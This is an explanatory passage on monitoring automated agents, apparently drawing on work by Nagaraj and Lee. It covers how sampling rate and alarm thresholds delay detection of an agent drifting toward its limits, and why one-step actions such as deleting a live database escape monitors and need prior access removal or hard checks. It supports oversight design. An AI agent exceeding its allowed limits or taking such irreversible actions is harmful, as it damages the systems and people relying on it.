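Pausing trading in one security can disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed almost 1,300 such pauses, mostly on exchange-traded funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds when some of those shares weren't trading. Similarly, stopping one group of agents may shift an overload to another part of the system, because other agents waiting for results may resend their requests.

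### Detecting danger and limiting harm

A detector can recognise a bad regime and still fail to prevent the damage if it acts too late. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose borrowing is drifting toward a limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. The monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the drift. The response takes another 0.05 seconds, so it takes effect in less than a fifth of the available time.

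If the same monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, it still needs about 35 readings, which take more than 17 minutes, so the agent passes the limit long before the monitor detects the drift. With these numbers, the readings have to be less than about 0.57 seconds apart to detect the drift in time. A stricter alarm threshold also delays detection. Reducing the false-alarm level in their formula from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the delay to about 7 seconds.

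Recognising a bad regime is also a separate problem from staying within the limit. An agent that behaves normally can exceed its limit through ordinary market fluctuations, with no bad regime to detect. It can also be in a bad regime for some time without exceeding the limit. To bound the probability of harm, an engineer therefore needs to know how good the detector is, how close the system normally is to its limit, and how fast it can move.

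Some actions, such as completing a trade, making a payment or deleting a database, can do their damage in one step, which leaves no time to respond. Nagaraj and Lee assume that nothing detects and blocks such an action before it takes effect, so monitoring can't change how often these actions occur in their model. With their illustrative probability of 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one in a year is 31%.

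Where the assumption holds, the only way to reduce the risk is to make the action impossible or rarer in advance, for example by removing an agent's access to the live database. Trading firms similarly check the size of every order before it reaches the market and reject oversized ones in any regime, whether or not a detector has raised an alarm.
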